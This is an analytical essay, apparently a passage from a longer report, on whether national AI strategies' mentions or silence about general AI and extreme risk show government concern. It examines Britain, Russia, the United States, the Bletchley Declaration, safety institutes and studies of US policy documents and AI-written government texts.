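A mention is fairly good evidence that someone in a government had thought about general AI or extreme risk, but it doesn't show how worried the government was. Silence is weaker evidence of a lack of concern. Nine of the 13 governments with a result in the tally signed an international declaration on the dangers of advanced AI in November 2023, and eight of those nine had published strategies that mentioned no extreme risk.

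### The case for counting

Strategies are public and dated, and most large countries have one, which is true of few other records of official thinking. Cabinet papers usually stay secret for decades, and ministers give too many speeches for anyone to read them all. A reader who doubts that China's State Council meant general AI can look up the phrase it used and dispute the interpretation.

Every department also wants its own programmes in the strategy, so a sentence about a technology that may be decades away needs somebody to defend it. Once the government has published that sentence, a civil servant who wants to hire an AI safety specialist can cite it as a promise, and a member of parliament can ask what the government has done about it.

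Russia's 2019 strategy includes the aim of creating general AI, and other Russian bodies are formally required to follow the strategy. Paragraph 3, in CSET's translation, makes it the basis for state programmes and for the planning documents of state-owned companies. President Putin also ordered the government to report to him on progress every year.

The texts are not closely comparable, though, because their lengths differ so much. Canada's has 260 words and Britain's about 25,000. Canada's four paragraphs had little room for AGI, but the British strategy could mention it without cutting other policies, such as a visa scheme.

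A government can also publish a promise and not act on it. The British government's progress report of July 2022 didn't mention the two actions on long-term and catastrophic risk in its AI strategy. Another action in the same list of ten led to a standard for algorithmic transparency that has been mandatory across central government since 2024, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). The strategy created no duties about how any AI system must behave, so its actions depended on officials following them up.

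### How a mention can overstate concern

A national strategy is partly an advertisement for the country. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) quotes Nadine Dorries, the minister who presented the British strategy to Parliament, as writing that it would "signal to the world" the country's intention to build the most pro-innovation regulatory environment anywhere. Much of the strategy is similarly promotional and seems to address investors, researchers and trading partners. A government writing for them might include a few lines on AGI just to look well informed.

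However, a warning about AGI is an odd thing to put in a brochure for investors. If it might have deterred companies that ministers wanted to attract, it is better evidence of concern than the same words in an ethics paper. The chance of deterring them was probably small, since DeepMind, the best-known AI company in London, itself talked openly about AGI.

The objection is more damaging to Russia's mention, because an ambition fits an advertisement perfectly.

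A mention may also reflect the views of very few people. The *State of AI Ethics Report* claims that the British strategy "owes enormously" to the AI Council's 16 recommendations, but the council hadn't recommended the passages on AGI. One well-placed adviser could have got them in, and the government's interest might have faded when that person changed jobs.

Russia's ambition could have had a similarly narrow origin. The philosopher Dubrovsky (2021), in *Задача создания Общего искусственного интеллекта и проблема сознания* (roughly, "The task of creating general AI and the problem of consciousness"), says that Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, led the work of promoting and organising Russian research on general AI. He doesn't say who wrote the strategy. But if the ambition came mainly from the bank, the strategy is weaker evidence of what the rest of the Russian state wanted.

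Governments should still be held to what their documents say, whoever suggested the wording. Putin approved the decree, and British ministers put their names to the strategy. The origin of a mention matters much more for predicting what a government will do than for deciding what it promised.

The simplest objection to treating a mention as a sign of concern is that a government can add a sentence on catastrophic risk in an afternoon, while funding a team to study the subject means paying salaries every year.

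### Mentions and details in 684 American documents

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured how often official texts mention a risk without saying much about it. They used 684 US federal documents from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The sample covered both proposed and enacted documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and January 2026.

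Each document received one of three scores for each of 24 risks:

- No coverage means that the document doesn't mention the risk.
- Minimal coverage is a brief mention of no more than a few sentences, without specific measures.
- Good coverage means explicit measures with clear procedures, typically taking up at least a paragraph.

The researchers then calculated two figures for each risk:

breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ 684

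depth = documents with good coverage ÷ documents that mention the risk

The table shows the risks closest to the subject of the tally, with two others for comparison.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% |
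| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Risks from interactions among AI systems | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |

Toxic content and AI pursuing its own goals each appear in 38 documents, so a count of mentions, like the one for national strategies, would rank them equally. But 17 of the documents on toxic content describe measures in detail, compared with 10 of those on AI pursuing its own goals.

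However, shallow treatment of risks is normal in American AI policy. No risk reached a depth of 50%. Almost half the documents mention security weaknesses, but they cover them in slightly less depth than AI pursuing its own goals. A government that gives extreme risk two sentences may therefore be treating it much as it treats other AI risks.

Hung and colleagues suggest that some of this could be "symbolic governance", in which officials acknowledge a risk but don't adopt measures that anyone can carry out or enforce. They add that a text's length and detail can't prove this by themselves, since a government may keep a text vague to stay flexible. Their data have other limits. A minor bill counts as much as a major executive order, many of the documents are proposals that never became law, and the archive leaves out general laws that could apply to AI without mentioning it.

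Most of the seven strategies that mention general AI would score low on this scale. Hung and colleagues count a document only if it addresses the risk itself, so the German, Danish and Norwegian definitions would score "no coverage". Britain's passage would fall between minimal and good. It is longer than a few sentences and leads to two actions, but neither seems to include a clear procedure.

### How silence can understate concern

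Governments write national AI strategies mainly to promote AI. Ministries for industry, science or digital affairs usually draft them, and their job is to help the sector grow. Officials who worry about disasters tend to work elsewhere and may write about them in defence papers, risk registers or answers to parliament. Norway and Poland left defence out of their strategies.

The United States is a clear case. President Trump's 2019 order on AI doesn't mention extreme risks, but that year's research plan has a heading on long-term AI safety. In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of risks that could cause human extinction or great damage to civilisation, including threats from emerging technologies. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation,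 published the assessment in 2024 and included a chapter on AI.

Both American documents date from before the end of 2022, and someone who read only the order would have missed them. But a later Congress passed the act, so it shows little about what Trump's officials were thinking in 2019.

Researchers will never be able to search some records of concern. Hung and colleagues, for instance, point out that their archive may lack secret documents on national security.

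A government's other documents don't always show a concern that its strategy leaves out. Britain's strategy covered AGI, but the government's earlier reply to the House of Lords didn't. Silence may also reflect a lack of concern. The best language models of 2019 could barely keep a story consistent for a page, and an official who thought general AI was a century away had little reason to mention it.

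A small calculation shows why a mention is stronger evidence than silence. Suppose that 30% of worried governments mention extreme risk in their strategies, and that 5% of unworried ones do so too, perhaps because an adviser slipped it in. These figures are invented, but the exact values don't matter much. If half of all governments are worried, then:

- After a mention, the chance that the government is worried rises from 50% to 86% (0.30 ÷ 0.35).
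- After silence, it falls from 50% to 42% (0.70 ÷ 1.65).

A strategy's silence on existential risk is weak evidence that the government was unconcerned, because most worried governments would be silent too. The omission would be stronger evidence if strategies normally had a section on extreme risk, but between 2017 and 2022 they had no such section.

### Did the tally predict what governments did later?

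Comparing the tally with what the same governments did afterwards is one way to test it. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety hosted by the British government. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This language would count as a mention of extreme risk if it appeared in a national strategy.

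A year later, nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that test advanced AI or study its safety. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Later conduct | Strategy mentioned general AI (7 countries) | Strategy didn't (6 countries) |
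|---|---|---|
| Signed the Bletchley Declaration | China, Germany, India, United Kingdom | Canada, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, UAE, United States |
| Founding member of the network | United Kingdom | Canada, Singapore, United States |
| Neither | Denmark, Norway, Russia | Estonia |

The countries that had been silent on general AI were, if anything, more likely to sign the declaration. Five of the six signed, compared with four of the seven that had mentioned it. This difference could easily be due to chance. If nine signatures were distributed at random among these 13 countries, the six silent ones would get at least five about a third of the time.

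The comparison looks similar for extreme risk. Eight of the nine signatories and three of the four network members had not mentioned it in their strategies. Another 12 signatories are on the list of 35 but have no result in the tally, so they can't be included in the comparison.

A signature is a flawed measure of conduct because it is also only a statement, and the declaration isn't legally binding. The British government also chose whom to invite, so the absence of Russia and Norway may reflect the guest list more than their views. Denmark and Estonia didn't sign separately, but the European Union did. Counting both countries as signatories would bring the totals to five of seven and six of six.

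Setting up a safety institute is better evidence of concern than a mention in a strategy, because an institute needs staff and money. Institutes are still hard to compare. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and counting only the members of the international network of institutes in 2024 misses governments that acted later, such as India's, which announced an institute in January 2025.

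### Why events after 2022 spoil the test

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before the tally's period ended. Within half a year, governments were facing public demands that hardly existed when they wrote their strategies. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) quotes the best-known one, a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company executives called for making it a global priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI".

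Russia, which wasn't at Bletchley, also changed its plans because of the new technology. In November 2023, Putin announced that a new edition of the Russian strategy would be substantially amended because of "a swift growth in technologies", according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. He put research on generative AI and large language models first.

Officials in a country that was silent in 2019 and signed in 2023 may therefore have been worried all along but left the subject out of a plan for economic growth. Or they may not have been worried in 2019, in which case their silence accurately reflected their views, and changed their minds when the technology improved. Later conduct can't show which happened, but internal papers from before ChatGPT might.

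Changes of government add to the problem. Trump signed the American order of 2019, but the Biden administration signed the declaration and set up the institute. The two administrations disagreed about much of AI policy.

Britain is the only country whose later actions support using the count as a measure of concern. It was the only government in the tally that had warned about AGI, and it went on to host the first summit on the subject and open one of the first two safety institutes. The warning may have helped by giving officials a policy to build on. More likely, Britain issued the warning and took the later steps because it had DeepMind and an unusually large number of researchers who worried about AGI, some of whom had access to ministers.

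### What happened to the mentions in later texts

The UK Government's next big AI plan, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), was published on 13 January. It has 50 recommendations and doesn't mention general AI, superintelligence or existential risk. Its author, the technology investor Matt Clifford, wrote that AI systems were "increasingly matching or surpassing humans across a range of tasks", but the conclusions he drew were about economic performance and national security. He considered investing too little much riskier than investing too much.

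Clifford had been one of the prime minister's representatives for the Bletchley summit and knew about the other dangers, so his plan is an unusually good example of silence that doesn't come from ignorance. The plan answered the question the government had asked him, which was how to get more out of AI.

He also recommended that the government continue to support and expand the AI Safety Institute, which he called the first body of its kind to test frontier models before their release. Between 2021 and 2025, then, Britain gained an institute but dropped the warning. Counting mentions would make this look like a loss of interest, though funding and staffing changed in almost the opposite direction.

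The meaning of "horizon scanning" changed similarly. In 2021 it described a plan to make the government more aware of AI safety. In Clifford's plan, it refers to a team that looks for useful AI products and helps departments try them out.

The 2025 plan wouldn't have qualified for the tally anyway, because it's an independent report. It also didn't replace the 2021 strategy. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* describes the plan as a supplement on infrastructure, adoption and skills, so the 2021 chapter on governing AI, including the passage on AGI, formally remains in place.

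### Silence in Washington, before and after

The American plan of July 2025, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Like the order of 2019, they do not mention general AI, superintelligence or existential risk.

The content had changed a good deal. In a passage on "interpretability, control, and robustness", the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* admits that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems "are poorly understood", which makes the systems hard to predict. It tells the defence research agency DARPA to lead a programme on these problems. It also warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose "novel national security risks", such as helping with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed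 American safety institute, to test for these risks. The White House's page on the plan lists that work under its own heading.

Readers may disagree about whether this counts as an extreme risk. The administration doesn't describe a catastrophe, and it says it wants control in order to make AI usable in high-stakes work such as defence. The passage on weapons comes closer, because an attack with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. A strict reader would record a zero, as for the 2019 text, although only the later text orders research on controlling AI.

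People who take AGI seriously disagreed about the plan. Martin and Kelly, in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, argue that the plan makes an AGI disaster more likely. They say it turns AI into a race between nations and removes rules that might slow down careless developers, so somebody may create AGI before anyone is ready to contain it. They want a binding international agreement on how companies and states develop AGI.

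Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, was much more positive and listed the testing of frontier models first. He cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The two views are compatible, since a government can fund useful safety tests and still speed up a dangerous race. Counting mentions can't settle the matter, because the text that Martin and Kelly consider so important for AGI never uses the term.

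Both countries also removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, with Britain's becoming the AI Security Institute. A keyword search for "AI safety institute" in later documents would suggest that both had closed.

### Russia and Canada

Russia kept its mention of general AI. DataGuidance's *Russia* reports that Putin's decree of 15 February 2024 added several definitions to the strategy, including one of "strong artificial intelligence". Russia thus gave general AI a formal definition while Britain and the United States were leaving the term out of their plans. The search didn't cover the full text of the amendments, which may also include a warning.

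The reasons given for Russia's revision had more to do with economics than with safety. One addition, quoted by TASS, cites new challenges from "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", meaning sanctions. This fits the earlier classification of Russia's mention as an ambition.

Canada moved in the opposite direction from Britain. Its first strategy had no mention, but its 2026 strategy has a weak one and new money for the country's safety institute.

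The four countries followed different paths, so whether a mention lasts seems to depend on the purpose of the next document. Russia revised its existing strategy and could build on the old passage, while Britain commissioned a new plan about growth.

### When language models write the documents

Counting mentions assumes that a person chose the words, which is becoming less certain. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, collected 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources, such as ministries, official newspapers and a military journal. They used Pangram, a commercial program, to estimate how much of each document a language model wrote, and compared the estimates for 2021 with those for 2024–2026.

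The results for 2021 were close to zero in every source. By early 2026, Pangram flagged on average about 7% of each document from the Chinese sources and 5% from the American ones, and four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. The average was 13% for the Chinese internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on AI. News releases from the White House science office and documents on AI in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules, showed no sign of AI writing.

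These numbers are rough because detection programs make mistakes, people can evade them, and there is limited independent evidence on how well Pangram handles Chinese. A flagged passage might also be a summary that a junior official produced after the real decisions had been made.

The low figures for 2021 are reassuring because the tally's latest text dates from that year. Later counts will be harder to interpret. If an official asks a language model for a chapter on the risks of AI, the model may add a paragraph on loss of control because such paragraphs are common in the texts it learned from, and the official may leave it in without much thought. Governments could then start to mention extreme risk in similar words without becoming any more worried. An official could just as easily ask for a cheerful document about growth and get one that mentions no risks.

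Researchers also use language models to analyze the documents. Hung and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score their whole collection, after comparing several models with human experts on six documents. Carvão and colleagues warn that commercial models' assessments of AI policy vary with the wording of the instructions and the choice of model. A future tally could involve one model scoring the concern in text that another model wrote, so it would be wise to keep the quoted passages where people can check them.

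### What a better measure would record

For each mention, a better measure would record the exact wording, what the government committed to do, how much money it provided, who had to do the work, and what they had done a few years later. The table is an attempt to apply this measure to the British strategy of 2021 and the American plan of 2025.

| | United Kingdom, 2021 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
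| Wording | "non-aligned" AGI and "catastrophic risks" | "novel national security risks"; AI that is hard to predict |
| Commitment | assess long-term risks; find out how to prevent catastrophes | test frontier models; start a research programme on understanding and controlling AI |
| Money | none | no sum given for either |
| Staff | Office for AI for the first action, nobody in charge of the second | CAISI and DARPA in charge; agencies told to recruit leading AI researchers |
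| Follow-up | none reported by December 2022 | depends on the agencies |

The American plan is more specific than the British one about commitments and staff. But the tally would record a mention of extreme risk for Britain and none for the United States, so a reader could easily conclude that Britain had the stronger policy.

It's probably best to keep the five entries separate, because a single score would require someone to decide how many million pounds should count as much as one sentence about AGI. Carvão and colleagues argue that every such scoring system contains value judgements and that its makers should publish their criteria and weights so that others can object, which is good advice for anyone who wants a single score.

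Official monitoring won't fill the gap by itself. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) uses Brazil's strategy to work out which indicators a government should track, and checks how they correspond to the strategy's structure. This is a sensible way to hold a government to its promises, but if a strategy doesn't mention extreme risk, the indicators normally won't cover it either.

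Money and staff are easier to trace once a government has a dedicated body, because that body will usually have a budget and a head who can answer questions. Hardly any country had such a body before 2023. For the strategies in the tally, a researcher would have to ask each ministry whether anyone worked on the subject and, in Britain's case, what happened to actions 9 and 10.
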